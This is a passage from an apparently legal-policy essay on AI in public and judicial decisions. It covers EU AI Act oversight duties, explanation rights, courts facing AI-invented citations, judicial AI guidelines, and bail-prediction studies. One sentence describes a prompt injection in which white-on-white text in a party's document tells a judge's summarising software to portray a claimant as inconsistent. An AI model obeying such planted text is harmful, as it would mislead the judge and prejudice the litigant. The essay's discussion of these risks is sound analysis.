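- It improves something that a person has already finished, such as the wording of a judgment.
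- It detects decision patterns, or departures from them, and isn't meant to replace or influence a finished human assessment without proper human review.
- It prepares for an assessment, for instance by translating or indexing the file.

A system that profiles people is always high-risk, whatever its task. Profiling means automatically using personal data to evaluate someone's health, work, finances or behaviour, so the system that gave Ilse a score of 71 can't qualify for the exemption.

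A tool that summarises three hundred pages of medical records in one page for a judge is harder to classify, because it seems preparatory but can also affect how she examines the case. The Commission's draft exempts preparatory functions only if they don't "structure or feed outputs that materially influence" the examination of a case. If the judge reads only the summary, whatever it leaves out can't influence her. The tool should probably count as high-risk when it replaces reading the file, and perhaps not when it only helps her find a page.

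The company that supplies the system decides whether the exemption applies. It must document its assessment, provide it to authorities on request, and register the system in an EU database. The 2026 amendment kept the registration duty, and the entry must still name the condition the supplier relies on, but it no longer has to summarise the supplier's reasons. An outsider who suspects that a court's summarising tool was wrongly exempted can therefore see which condition the supplier claimed, but cannot see its reasons in the database.

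The AI Act is stricter than the GDPR about human involvement. An organisation can avoid the rule in Article 22 of the GDPR by properly involving a person in the decision. Under the AI Act, the European Commission explains, human involvement "has no effect on the classification", because it doesn't change what the system is for. At most, it can help show that the system's task is narrow or preparatory. An agency also can't avoid the rules by splitting one scoring system into three harmless-looking modules, since the draft treats them as a single system if their joint output materially influences a decision. The system that scores Ilse therefore stays high-risk even if a careful caseworker decides her claim.

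The Act also has gaps. According to the law firm Cuatrecasas, the draft's courts category leaves out systems used by lawyers because they don't act on behalf of a judicial authority. The same drafting software could therefore be high-risk when a judge uses it but unregulated when the agency's lawyer does. That makes sense if the danger lies in who decides, but a judge with two hours for a case may copy a great deal from the better-written brief.

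Whether a system is high-risk depends on the use its supplier intended, so a general chatbot doesn't become high-risk just because a judge consults it. A court that adopted the chatbot for deciding cases could take on a supplier's duties, because it would have changed the intended purpose. The Act's definition of AI also leaves out software that only executes rules written entirely by people. If officials set every weight in a table of forty questions, the AI Act probably doesn't apply to it, but Article 22 does if the table alone determines the outcome of a claim.

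### The ban on predicting crime from a profile

The Act prohibits a few uses of AI outright. One is using profiling or personality traits alone to assess or predict the risk that a person will commit a crime. The recital gives examples of such details, including nationality, place of birth, number of children, debt and type of car. The ban has applied since 2 February 2025, and a company that breaks it risks a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

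The ban is based on the presumption of innocence, so it would apply even to a system that made excellent predictions. This makes it one of the few parts of the Act that match Tasioulas's position. The EU is also stricter here than Huq, who accepted predictions based on statistics about similar people.

But the ban is narrow, again because of the word "solely". It doesn't cover AI that supports a human assessment of somebody's involvement in a crime, if that assessment is already based on objective and verifiable facts directly linked to a crime. Police tools that predict reoffending from more than a profile are high-risk instead of prohibited. Suppose that a score combines a man's age, postcode and debts. The police may not use it to pick him out as a future burglar. If the developer adds his two convictions for burglary, the score probably becomes high-risk instead of prohibited, even if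 the postcode still has the greatest weight. As with the clerk who signs a letter because of a credit score, one addition can change the legal category without changing the result very much.

### What an overseer must be able to do

Article 14 sets the standard for human oversight. The supplier has to design a high-risk system so that people can effectively oversee it while it is in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people assigned to oversight must be able to:

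- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for faults and unexpected behaviour
- stay aware of automation bias, especially when the system makes recommendations to a human decision-maker
- interpret its output correctly
- decide in any particular situation not to use it, or to disregard, override or reverse its output
- interrupt it with a stop button or something similar

Much of this comes from the 2019 Guidelines. The power not to use the system in a particular case is close to what the experts called being "in command". Article 14 made this advice a design requirement.

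Article 26 adds duties for the deployer, the organisation that uses the system. Ilse's agency would have to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and give them the support they need. It would have to follow the supplier's instructions, monitor the system, suspend its use if it presents a serious enough risk, and keep its automatic logs for at least six months. It would also have to ensure that the data it enters are relevant and sufficiently representative, so far as it controls them. Finally, it would have to tell Ilse that it is using a high-risk system to make or help make a decision about her, since she can't object to a system she doesn't know about.

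The two articles sensibly divide the work between supplier and agency, since a caseworker needs both a screen that explains the score and more than forty seconds per file to use it. But neither article requires anybody to look at Ilse's case. The overseer has to be *able* to override the system in a particular situation, and an agency could comply while its overseers look closely at only one refusal in twenty.

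Whether an overseer has this ability is hard to check from outside because, as Bauer (2026) points out in *Doctrine as a Fixed Point*, it leaves no trace in the output. A refusal letter looks the same whether or not a capable person stood ready to stop it. A regulator can see that the agency assigned and trained someone, but Bauer considers this a poor proxy. The ability also tends to decay when the system is good, since the overseer rarely needs it. Bauer, who runs a compliance firm, argues that only money can make the claim credible, so a supplier should promise to pay a large sum when the human fallback fails. That might persuade an agency to trust a supplier, but it would do little for a claimant, who isn't a party to the contract and may never find out that the fallback failed. A regulator could learn more by feeding the system some deliberately wrong scores and counting how many the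 overseers stop.

The 2026 amendment relaxed a related duty. The original Act required organisations to do their best to ensure that staff who work with AI know enough about it. Now they only have to take measures to support that knowledge and needn't guarantee any particular level. Article 26's requirement for competent overseers is unchanged, but it covers only high-risk systems and doesn't apply yet.

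### The explanation owed to the person affected

The AI Act gives Ilse no right to have a person make or review the decision, but she can complain to the authority that supervises AI systems in her country. Under Article 86 (*Right to explanation of individual decision-making*), the agency must also give her "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision.

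This right is useful because the GDPR's clearest right to an explanation is limited to solely automated decisions. Article 86 covers any decision the agency took *on the basis of* a high-risk system's output, so it still applies when a person was carefully involved. The decision must have a legal or similarly significant effect, and Ilse must consider that it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights. Her own view of the harm is enough to start with. Article 86 doesn't apply where another EU law already gives her the same right.

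How much she would learn is uncertain. The agency might write that software estimated the risk that her claim would fail, that the score was 71 out of 100, and that the caseworker refused the claim because the hospital reports didn't show that she was unable to work. This describes the system's role and the main elements of the decision, but not what produced the 71. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, the Court of Justice required an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to a person's data to produce an automated credit score. Judges could read the same requirement into the word "meaningful" in Article 86. But the article refers to the system's role in the procedure, and a court could reasonably decide that this doesn't cover how the score was calculated.

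The statement about the caseworker may be the most valuable part. To describe the system's role truthfully, the agency has to say how much the score counted. If it writes "slightly" but refuses 97% of claimants who score above 70, Ilse's lawyer can point to the mismatch under both Article 86 and the SCHUFA test of strong reliance.

### A gate and a switch

Baum and Laux argue that Article 22 of the GDPR and Article 14 of the AI Act call for different human roles, although people often treat them as two versions of one requirement. The test in Article 22, as worded, is whether a human took part in the decision. Baum and Laux compare this person to a gate, because nothing gets through without her. The test in Article 14 is whether a human can effectively oversee the system. This person is more like a switch, because the process runs without her but she can redirect or stop it. Under their definition,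 an overseer must be systematically prepared for the task, consciously able to monitor and intervene, and in a position to reduce the risks substantially.

Giving people the power to stop automated decisions can protect claimants better than requiring human approval for each one. Imagine two agencies that each process 400 refusals a day. In the first, two caseworkers must approve every letter, and they click through them in batches. In the second, letters go out automatically after two days unless someone stops them. Two trained analysts spend those days on the 30 cases where the software is least certain or the claimant's situation is most unusual. They phone people, read medical reports and stop a letter when something is wrong. The second agency will probably catch more mistakes, because the first has very little oversight even though a human approves every letter.

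Baum and Laux are right about this, but three features of the law make the contrast less sharp than the two metaphors suggest.

Regulators and courts look beyond the literal wording of the GDPR's Article 22 and already discount a gatekeeper who approves everything without considering it, so the first agency's refusals would probably count as solely automated. The second agency's would too, unless an analyst had considered the particular case. Both agencies would need a law that authorises automation. The AI Act doesn't provide one because it leaves the GDPR's rules in place, so an agency with excellent oversight under Article 14 of the Act can still break Article 22.

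A caseworker who decides with the help of a score may also have to oversee the system that produces it. Article 14 mentions systems that make recommendations to human decision-makers, so its drafters must have expected the overseer and the decision-maker to be the same person quite often. Baum and Laux accept that one person can hold both roles but warn that they conflict. Ilse's caseworker has to close files, and the score helps her do that. She is also supposed to watch for signs that the score is failing, which means doubting a tool that helps her finish her work on time. Baum and Laux suggest having someone else look for patterns across many decisions, or designing the system to expose disagreement between the caseworker and an independent benchmark. After years of working with the score, the caseworker may also come to see back injuries as the software classifies them, and her judgement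 is then no longer an independent check, even when she overrides the score.

Article 14 also bars an organisation from acting on a system's remote identification of someone by their face or another physical feature until at least two people have separately confirmed the match. EU or national law can waive this requirement in policing, migration, border control and asylum if it would be disproportionate. The legislators could therefore have written a binding rule requiring human involvement in court judgments too, but they left that matter to a recital.

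The two articles also fit different ideas of what people are owed. If Ilse's letter is one of the 370 that the analysts never opened, no person considered her claim. Huq could accept that if the system as a whole makes few mistakes and someone corrects it when it goes wrong, but Tasioulas could not, because nobody answers to Ilse for the refusal. Article 22 has exceptions, but it concerns the individual decision, so it protects something that good oversight of a system can't replace.

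### A decision that only a human may take

The EU's Platform Work Directive of October 2024 sets a stricter rule for people who find work through digital platforms, such as drivers and couriers. Under Article 10, only a human being may decide to restrict, suspend or terminate a worker's account or contract, or make any other decision that harms the worker equally.

The directive's rule has none of the exceptions in Article 22 of the GDPR. A platform can't argue that automation was necessary for the contract, and the worker can't consent to it. Under the GDPR, Uber could at least try to fit its automated suspensions of drivers into one of the exceptions.

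If the directive only required a human to decide, that person could still rubber-stamp the software's recommendations and suspend four hundred drivers in an afternoon. To prevent this, the directive requires platforms to have enough staff to oversee the software's decisions, with the competence, training and authority to override them. Platforms may not dismiss or discipline these staff for doing that job. The AI Act has no such protection, although a caseworker who departs from the score too often may well worry about her next appraisal. The directive also requires platforms to evaluate, at least every two years, how the software's decisions affect workers, with workers' representatives taking part.

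The platform must give the worker written reasons by the day a suspension takes effect, and must answer any request for a review within two weeks. By contrast, seven years passed between the suspension of some Uber drivers and the Dutch fine. The directive also covers software that only supports a decision, so a platform can't avoid the duty to explain by having an employee give final approval.

The rule has drawbacks. If someone uses a stolen account to pick up passengers at three in the morning, a person has to be awake to suspend it, because Article 10 makes no exception for urgent cases. A large platform can afford a night shift more easily than a small one. The rule also protects couriers but not benefit claimants, and the arguments for a human decision don't explain the difference. Losing an account and losing a disability benefit both cut off a person's income, and Ilse is less likely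 than a courier to find another source. EU lawmakers adopted the rule as part of labour law, where workers had unions to press for it.

Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write the directive into national law. The deadline matters more than it would for a regulation like the GDPR, which binds companies directly, because a directive binds only governments. In a country that missed the deadline, a courier can't sue a private platform on the basis of Article 10 alone. She can ask a court to interpret national law in line with the directive as far as that law's wording allows, and in some circumstances she can claim compensation from the state for its delay.

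### What binds, and from when

The AI Act's duties for high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2026, but the AI part of the Digital Omnibus postponed them. Parliament voted for it on 16 June 2026 and the Council on 29 June, and both signed it on 8 July. According to the law firm Cooley, it was published on 24 July and entered into force on 27 July, less than a week before the old deadline.

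| Text | Legal force | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Ethics Guidelines | expert advice | published April 2019 |
| Declaration on Digital Rights | political commitment | signed December 2022 |
| Recital 61, on final decisions by humans | guides interpretation | part of the Act since 2024 |
| Commission guidelines on high-risk systems | the Commission's own reading, not binding | draft of May 2026 |
| Ban on predicting crime solely from a profile | binding | since 2 February 2025 |
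| Article 86, on explanation | binding | 2 August 2026, but unclear in practice |
| Articles 14 and 26, for the uses in Annex III | binding | from 2 December 2027 |
| Articles 14 and 26, for AI in regulated products | binding | from 2 August 2028 |
| Platform Work Directive | binds member states | national laws due by 2 December 2026 |

The Commission's guidelines matter because regulators will probably follow them, but the European Commission (2026) acknowledges that only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act with final authority. Kowalski expected the final version by the end of 2026.

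The official reason for the delay was that technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. The standards are supposed to specify what an effectively overseen system looks like in practice, and a supplier who follows them is presumed to have complied. Europe's standards bodies missed their deadlines of April and August 2025. According to European Parliament Research, they had published one standard for high-risk systems by October 2026, on quality management, and were still developing the rest. The vagueness that Metzinger complained about in 2019 is now in the word "effectively" in Article 14, which mostly engineers on technical committees will define.

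The delay has made it unclear whether the right to an explanation in Article 86 applies yet. The amendment postponed three sections of the Act, and Article 86 isn't in any of them, so on paper it has applied since 2 August 2026. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the article that defines those systems is in one of the postponed sections. Ilse could argue that Annex III already names software like her agency's and that the definition needs no further step. The agency could reply that no system is legally high-risk before December 2027. The agency's reading seems somewhat stronger, because a right that depends on a category is hard to apply before the category exists, but it would mean that lawmakers left in force a right that covered nothing.

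Many systems already in use will not have to comply even in December 2027. Under the transitional rule, which the European Union kept and clarified in the amendment, the Act's high-risk duties apply to a system that was on the market before that date only if its design changes significantly afterwards. The rule goes by the date the first unit of that type and model went on sale, so a supplier can keep selling the unchanged product without new duties. Only systems intended for public authorities have a final deadline, which is 2 August 2030. If Ilse's agency bought its scoring software in 2025 and leaves the design unchanged, it may have more than three and a half years before it must show that someone can effectively oversee the software. The software behind her refused car loan has no final deadline, so a bank that never significantly changes its scoring model might never have to comply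 with Article 14, although Article 22 would still apply to the loans it refuses.

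## Where courts and judges draw the line

The EU's statement that judges should make the final decision is in a recital, and the AI Act's duties for court software don't apply until December 2027. Judges can already use chatbots on their phones, so courts in several countries have had to decide for themselves how much of a judgment AI may write. Most accept that AI may help a judge but not replace one. They disagree about what counts as help, and they can rarely tell when a judge has relied on AI for more than that.

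### A ruling that cited a case nobody could find

In *FJL v TGO* (2026), a case in the High Court of South Africa, a divorced father wanted to move his two children from a private school to a cheaper public one. An acting judge (a lawyer sitting temporarily as a judge) refused. He later ordered that the children stay at the private school while the father tried to appeal. The father challenged that second order, and shortly before the hearing his lawyers sent the court a list of errors in the acting judge's ruling. Both sides agreed there were 11, although the table in the judgment has 12 entries.

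Most of the errors concerned real cases. The acting judge gave the wrong reference for some and attributed passages from elsewhere to others. He also cited a case that didn't exist, *Lubbe v Volkswagon SA*, in five paragraphs. In some places he credited the mother's barrister with the faulty references, but the father's lawyers accepted that the barrister had supplied none of them.

All three appeal judges upheld the order. Two thought it was correct and declined to discuss AI. The third, Justice Ingrid Opperman, wrote separately. She considered AI the most plausible explanation for the invented case, but made no finding that the acting judge had used it. He had not yet had a chance to explain himself, and she thought it would be improper to ask him in private.

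Opperman based her reasoning on section 34 of the South African Constitution, which entitles everyone to have a legal dispute "decided in a fair public hearing" before a court or another independent and impartial tribunal. The section covers disputes that can be resolved by applying law, and she wrote that the names of non-existent cases are not law, because other people must be able to find and check the law. She added that she would have found the father's rights had been infringed if she had been able to conclude that "the true decision maker was a machine". Handing the decision to a robot would also have broken the acting judge's oath of office.

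Her point about checkable law applies to any careless judge. If the acting judge had misremembered *Lubbe*, the father would have had the same complaint. Only her second point is about machines. Webber Wentzel notes that because this point is hypothetical, it doesn't bind other courts, though they may find it persuasive.

Opperman then applied real authorities to the facts and made the same order as the acting judge. On her view, a machine could have given the father the right result and still have violated his rights. She agrees with Tasioulas on this and disagrees with Huq, who would ask what better decision the father had missed out on. She sent her judgment to the Legal Practice Council, which regulates South African lawyers, so it could investigate the acting judge's conduct.

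### What an invented citation proves

A Canadian court drew a firmer conclusion from similar evidence. On 22 April 2026, Quebec's Superior Court annulled an arbitrator's award on a contractual time limit in a dispute between an association of residential care providers and a public health body. According to Mayer Brown's *Canadian Court Annuls Arbitral Award for Delegation to AI* (2026), this was the first publicly reported annulment of an award because of AI-generated reasoning. Sookman (2026), a Canadian lawyer's blog post, reproduces the judgment's main passages in translation. Every authority on which the arbitrator based his own reasoning was invented. The court found it more likely than not that he had delegated his authority to AI and failed to review its output. It relied on the old principle that whoever decides a case must have heard it.

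Invented citations prove that somebody copied text without checking it, but not who decided the case. The arbitrator might have read the whole file, decided that the claim was late, and then asked a chatbot to write up the reasons. The court's answer was that looking up the cases might have changed his mind. If checking a conclusion against the law is part of deciding, an arbitrator who skips the check hasn't finished deciding, even if he reached the conclusion himself.

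Courts also differ on what should happen to a decision that contains such citations. Opperman quotes a July 2026 judgment in which India's Supreme Court declared that a decision relying on fake precedents is "no decision in the eyes of the law", even if the precedents did not affect the result. The Quebec court said that an award might survive if the arbitrator had used AI very little or only on a minor issue. In South Africa, both sides agreed that the acting judge's order was valid until a higher court changed it.

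Suppose Ilse wins her benefit appeal in a carefully reasoned judgment with one invented case in a footnote. Under the Indian rule, she loses her victory and has to start again. The rule may make judges more careful, but it harms litigants who did nothing wrong. Quebec's approach is fairer to her, but it requires an argument about how much the footnote mattered.

All these courts found the problem only because the software had produced fabricated material. A judge could have a model write an entire judgment with genuine citations, and the losing party would probably never know. Webber Wentzel points out that South African judges' deliberations are confidential and that the law presumes judges keep their oath unless there is cogent evidence otherwise. The best evidence is in the drafts, which the litigant can't see. As models produce fewer fake cases, the evidence those fakes provide will disappear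 too.

Requiring judges to disclose their use of AI would help. The official guidance for England and Wales doesn't generally oblige judges to describe their preparatory work, and under New Zealand's, they needn't disclose using a chatbot. Guidelines that a Council of Europe body adopted in December 2025 give the parties a right to know which parts of a decision AI assisted, but aren't binding. According to press reports, a draft South African policy would require judges to name the tool they used and describe any material contribution it made.

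Judges can object that they have never had to disclose which paragraphs a clerk drafted, but clerks now use AI too. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Two Federal Judges Apologize For Issuing Opinions With AI Hallucinations* (2025) reports that two American federal judges withdrew opinions with made-up citations that year after an intern and a law clerk had used generative AI. A duty on judges to disclose AI use would need a matching duty on their staff, because a judge who doesn't know that a draft came from a chatbot can neither disclose that nor check the draft as carefully as it needs.

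### The older law on borrowed words

Lawyers argued about who really wrote a decision long before chatbots. In *The Honourable Mr Justice Claude*, Milo (2026) describes a South African arbitration in which, as the arbitrator's young assistant, he wrote the first draft of the award. The losing company found out from the bill and challenged the award in court. The Supreme Court of Appeal upheld the award because the parties had agreed that the assistant would do substantive work. It said the question was whether the arbitrator "exercised his own judgment in deciding the issues".

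Canada's Supreme Court reached a similar position in *Cojocaru*, where a trial judge had copied large parts of the plaintiffs' submissions almost word for word. Lee (2026), in *What Happens If a Judge Used AI to Write the Decision*, explains that copying invalidates a judgment only if a reasonable person would conclude that the judge had not considered the issues and decided them independently.

Both tests concern whether the judge did the thinking, so a judge who had properly considered an AI draft could pass them. Lee, a Canadian lawyer, expects that a judgment written with AI would probably fail. That seems too pessimistic for a draft the judge has checked closely, but copying from a chatbot is worse than copying from a brief in one respect, because nobody can answer text that only the judge has seen. In *Cojocaru*, the other side had read the plaintiffs' submissions and could answer them.

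### A judge accused of deciding by machine

One litigant tried to sue the judge. T. Matthew Phillips was getting divorced in Nevada when Judge Mari Parlade rejected five of his motions as frivolous because they lacked a required heading. According to Yona, in *No Can Sue*, Phillips said that the heading was there but not in capital letters. He inferred that software had read the motions and that the judge had not. (A tired clerk with a checklist could have made the same mistake.)

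American judges are immune from lawsuits over their judicial acts, even malicious ones. Phillips, who sued Judge Parlade, argued that a ruling made wholly by AI was not a judicial act. On 12 August 2026 a federal court rejected the argument and dismissed the case, on the ground that issuing a ruling is "clearly a normal judicial function". The court didn't decide whether Parlade had used AI, and Berman (2026), in *Absolute Judicial Immunity Applies Even IF a Judge's Decision Was "Wholly" Made by AI*, writes that nothing in the decision supports the claim that she had.

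The ruling protects the judge from being sued, but it doesn't permit judges to let AI decide, and Phillips could still appeal the judge's decision. In deciding whether a judge can be sued, the official act counts as the judge's own, even if another person or an AI did the reasoning. A litigant with the same suspicion therefore has to rely on an appeal or a disciplinary complaint, where the lack of evidence is again a problem.

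In February 2026 the Fifth Circuit, an American federal appeal court, noted that a trial judge had told a newspaper about using AI to assist his work on an election case. The court responded only with a warning, quoting a senator's view that AI "must not be a substitute for legal judgment" (The Volokh Conspiracy's *Fifth Circuit Comments on District Judge's Discussion of Using AI* (2026)).

### How far a score may count towards a sentence

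Judges were concerned about risk scores before chatbots became an issue. In Wisconsin, the pre-sentence report on a defendant named Eric Loomis included scores from COMPAS, a commercial program that estimates the risk of reoffending. The trial judge ruled out probation because of the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's history, and risk tools that suggested he was "extremely high risk to re-offend". Loomis argued that he couldn't challenge a score whose calculation was a trade secret, and that it was based on what other people had done.

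In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld Loomis's sentence but limited the use of risk scores. A judge may not use a score to determine whether an offender goes to prison or how severe the sentence is, or as the determining factor in whether the offender can be supervised safely in the community. The judge must also give other reasons that independently support the sentence. Any report that contains a score must include a warning that the method is secret, that nobody had yet validated the tool on Wisconsin's population, that some studies suggested it overstated the risk for minority offenders, and that such tools need constant monitoring.

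The court gave two reasons for these limits. First, COMPAS identifies high-risk groups, not high-risk individuals, so a young, unemployed man who was first arrested at an early age can score high for violence without ever having been violent. Second, a sentence also has to punish and deter, and a prediction of reoffending doesn't measure how well a sentence would do either. Huq would set much the same limits.

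The limit is hard to apply, because the court also allowed judges to use scores to divert low-risk offenders from prison. If two burglars have identical records but different scores, a judge can divert one because of his low score and imprison the other. The scores have then determined who goes to prison, yet the judge can truthfully write that the second burglar's crime and record support his sentence. The rule therefore constrains judges' written reasons more than their decisions. The EU's SCHUFA test is better in this respect, because a lender's many decisions show whether it draws strongly on a score.

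### What the written rules allow

Courts have also begun to write rules in advance. According to CFJC Today's *Quebec courts say generative AI cannot replace judges' reasoning* (2026), Quebec's courts did so after the newspaper *La Presse* reported in March 2026 that a judge's decision cited nonexistent cases. The Cour supérieure du Québec's *Lignes directrices sur l'utilisation de l'intelligence artificielle générative par les juges*, dated 31 August 2026 and shared by the province's other courts, describe judging as an exclusively human act.

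Article 15 of Italy's AI law of September 2025 reserves for judges every decision on interpreting and applying the law, assessing facts and evidence, and issuing rulings. *Ia, banche dati giurisprudenziali, anonimizzazione e tutela del dato* (Iannone, 2026) describes this law and the guidelines for courts that UNESCO published in 2025.

| Rules | Kept for the judge | What AI may do | On breach |
|---|---|---|---|
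| Quebec guidelines | legal reasoning, weighing evidence, the outcome, drafting the reasons | descriptive summaries, chronologies, finding information in a given document | no penalty, but the judge answers for every error |
| Italy's Article 15 | decisions on law, facts, evidence and rulings | organising court services, simplifying judicial work, related administration | binding, but the article sets no penalty of its own |
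| UNESCO guidelines | the merits; AI output may not replace expert testimony | ten listed uses, including summaries, comparing texts and structuring arguments | not binding |

China's Supreme People's Court took a similar position in a December 2022 opinion that bars AI from deciding in place of a judge, however far the technology develops. The rule therefore doesn't depend on the technology's current defects, whereas Quebec's caution comes partly from the lack of an approved and secure tool.

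The rules differ on whether judges may use AI for legal reasoning and for drafting judgments. UNESCO's list includes brainstorming and examining alternative explanations of a legal question, so the judge in Ilse's appeal could ask a chatbot for the best argument against the result she has in mind. In Quebec that would count as legal reasoning, and the guidelines advise against using AI for it. Italy's judicial council, in recommendations of October 2025, accepts AI support for drafting judgments as long as the judge checks the output critically. Quebec's judges shouldn't use AI to draft any part of their reasons, though they may have it correct or translate texts they have written, other than draft judgments.

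Quebec's strictness has a practical side. Judges there would be typing confidential drafts into a commercial product, and the guidelines warn that documents from the parties may contain hidden instructions. An agency's lawyer could put a line in white text on a white page that tells the software to describe Ilse as inconsistent. The judge would see only the summary. (The province's Superior Court had begun testing specialised chatbots for judges in autumn 2025, according to the Comité d'action, a Canadian committee on court modernisation, but the guidelines state that no approved tool is available yet.)

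The guidelines' central distinction is between descriptive and normative selection. AI may assist with descriptive selection, which means reporting who said what and in what order. Normative selection, which means deciding what is relevant, decisive or credible, belongs to the judge. The distinction works for a chronology of dates that the judge has already picked out, but it works badly for a one-page summary of Ilse's three hundred pages of medical records, because a summary has to leave things out. If the summary includes both of her operations but omits a nurse's note that she couldn't get out of bed, the software has in effect decided that the note wasn't relevant.

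The guidelines address this by requiring the judge to check all generated content against its source. A judge who does that will find the nurse's note, but will also have read most of the file. The guidelines acknowledge that checking can cancel out the time saved. Judges who are short of time are the most likely to want a summary and the least likely to check it, and the guidelines set no penalty for failing to check.

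### At which step a person decides

Some courts have gone beyond general chatbots and built systems for particular kinds of case. An article by a doctoral researcher at the University of Galway, published on the South African site Stuff, describes three such systems.

Frankfurt's district court has tested a system called Frauke on air passenger claims, which are numerous and similar. Frauke analyses earlier rulings and prepares passages of text. The judge decides the case first, then assembles the judgment from those passages. However, when ready-made text is available for the usual results, an unusual one may be more work for the judge.

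Taiwan's pilot reverses the order by having the software answer first. In cases of drunk driving and aiding fraud, the system produces a complete draft with the facts, reasons, citations and verdict, which the judge reviews and can issue with or without changes. The judge legally makes the decision, since the draft has no effect without approval, but has to find a reason to depart from the software's answer. An optional checklist attached to the Quebec guidelines includes a question about whether judges formed their own analysis before they consulted the tool. A judge in Taiwan's pilot could also do this by reading the file first, but the system works whether or not the judge does.

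Estonia has no "robot judge", although *Wired* reported in 2019 that the country was designing one for small claims, and the story has circulated ever since. Estonia's justice ministry denied in 2022 that there was any such project. The country does have a partly automated procedure for money claims, overseen by human clerks, with a limit of €7,000 according to Stuff. If a debtor objects, the creditor needs an ordinary court case to win, so the automation mostly handles debts that nobody contests. But a debtor who doesn't understand the letter, and so never objects, may lose without anyone having considered her side.

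### What consent changes

The American Arbitration Association, a private body that runs arbitrations, introduced an "AI Arbitrator" in November 2025 for low-value construction disputes that need no witnesses. According to Milo, the software reads and summarises both sides' submissions, the parties check the summaries, and the software drafts an award. A trained human arbitrator then reviews and finalises it.

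Letting the parties check the software's summary is a useful addition. If it is wrong about why a builder stopped work, the builder can correct it before anyone decides the case, which the losing side in Taiwan's pilot apparently can't do. The check doesn't protect the builder from bad reasoning in the draft award, which the parties don't check.

The procedure is less automated than its name suggests, since a person still takes the last step. But arbitration could go further than a court in using AI. An arbitrator's power comes mainly from the parties' agreement, so the legitimacy argument, that no state has appointed the machine to judge, is weaker here. Milo thinks that properly informed parties can agree to give AI a more substantive role. For example, two construction firms might reasonably prefer a cheap decision in two weeks to a better one in a year.

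The same reasoning explains the annulment in Quebec. The parties had chosen a particular man to decide their dispute and hadn't agreed to let a chatbot do it. The arbitrator's authority came from their consent to him personally, so he couldn't pass it on without asking them.

Consent is less convincing when one side writes the contract. A phone company could put AI arbitration in paragraph 43 of its standard terms, and few customers would read it or be able to remove it. Ilse has no contract with the benefits agency, and she can't get her benefit from another state. Her agreement to a machine's decision would therefore be meaningful only if she could have a human decision on the same terms and without a longer wait.

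### Mechanical decisions and two tiers of justice

Sir Geoffrey Vos wants human judges to stay central to final decisions, but he has also suggested where they might not be needed. In a speech in November 2024, he described a spectrum of decisions that AI might make or help to make. At one end he put "broadly mechanical decisions", such as calculating a pension or benefit, or damages and lost earnings after an injury. Using AI for these would probably save time and money. He called for discussion of whether this use of AI would violate essential human rights, and a year later for a serious debate about which rights people should have.

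The Galway researcher objects that this would create two tiers of justice, in which some people present their case to a judge and machines process the rest. In the researcher's view, only the first group would get the fair trial guaranteed by Article 6 of the European Convention. That legal claim is unsettled because no European court has decided whether a tribunal must be human, but the objection doesn't depend on it. Vos's examples are mostly about pensioners, benefit claimants and injured people. If machines decided their cases while judges still heard companies' commercial disputes, the division would largely follow wealth.

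Defenders of Vos can answer that courts already have tiers. A small claim gets an hour of a judge's time, a commercial dispute may get weeks, and some people give up before they get any. If Lord Briggs is right that AI-drafted claims will flood the courts, the realistic alternative to a quick machine decision may be a two-year wait for a judge. If the machine were more accurate than the judge, people in the lower tier would get the better decisions. So the objection is strongest where the machine is compulsory, no better than a judge, and expensive to appeal.

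The researcher is right that deciding which cases are mechanical is itself a judgement. Suppose Ilse has won her benefit and the agency sets it at €640 a month, after deducting €210 because her adult son lives with her. The subtraction is mechanical, but her son sleeps there three nights a week and pays rent somewhere else. Whether he "lives with" her is a question of law and fact that a judge might need a morning to decide. The form records the answer as a ticked box, so nobody can see that the case is difficult until somebody asks about the son.

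A legislature could sort cases in advance by subject, as Germany does when it allows full automation of decisions that leave officials no discretion. Such a rule is open and predictable, but it would classify Ilse's case by type without taking account of the problem with her son. A limit on the amount at stake is even simpler to apply, but €3,000 is trivial for an insurer and nearly five months of benefit for Ilse. If the court used software to pick out the difficult cases, the software would have to include the right questions, and Ilse's first form did not.

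The parties could sort the cases themselves if either could move a case to a judge on request. This resembles the Estonian objection, and it would let a judge consider the son as long as Ilse knew that he mattered. Well-advised litigants would use the option more, as Huq complains they do with appeals. For benefits, a one-way design would be safer, with the machine awarding the full amount claimed but sending anything less to a person. That design wouldn't work for Vos's other example, because a machine that awards an injured cyclist everything she asks for has also decided against the driver who has to pay.

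## How well AI decides cases compared with judges

Vos's idea of giving machines the mechanical cases assumes that machines would decide them at least as well as people do. Researchers testing this have to choose a standard for a correct decision, and much of the disagreement about their results is over that choice.

### Predicting who will come back to court

Bail seems the easiest decision on which to compare AI with judges, because New York's law tells judges to consider only whether a defendant is likely to flee, and anyone can check later whether a released defendant came back. In 2018 Jon Kleinberg and colleagues tested software that made this prediction from the information judges have at a bail hearing, such as the charge and the criminal record. The law professor Eric Posner and the researcher Shivam Saran report in *Judge AI* (2026) that the software predicted flight much better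 than the judges did, and that using it in their place could have cut the number of people jailed by 41.9% without any increase in crime.

When a judge jails a defendant before trial, nobody can observe whether he would have returned to court if released, so the data for comparing AI with judges are incomplete. Researchers can assume that he would have behaved like released defendants with the same charge and record. But the judge may have jailed him because of something the record leaves out, such as a remark about a brother abroad, and in that case he was a greater risk than those defendants.

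Differences between judges offer a partial solution. Suppose two judges get similar cases, but one releases 90 of every 100 defendants and the other releases 80. Researchers can have the software choose which 10 of the lenient judge's 90 it would have jailed, then compare the remaining 80 with the strict judge's 80. Everyone in both groups was released, so their outcomes are on record. Kleinberg and colleagues made comparisons of this kind. The method still can't show what would have happened to the 10 people whom even the lenient judge jailed.

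It is also unclear whether the judges predicted flight poorly or pursued an aim that the legislature had rejected. Posner and Saran note that many of them considered public safety and the seriousness of the charge, which New York's law excluded. A formalist, who thinks judges should apply the law as written, would fault the judges either way. A legal realist, who thinks judges do and often should weigh fairness and consequences too, might say they were protecting the public from a badly written statute.

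### A commander who was sorry and one who was not

Predicting whether a defendant will flee is only a small part of judging. To test AI on a whole decision, Posner and Saran (2025) gave OpenAI's GPT-4o, then a leading model, a simulated appeal in a war-crimes case. Holger Spamann and Lars Klöhn had earlier given the same appeal to 31 American federal judges.

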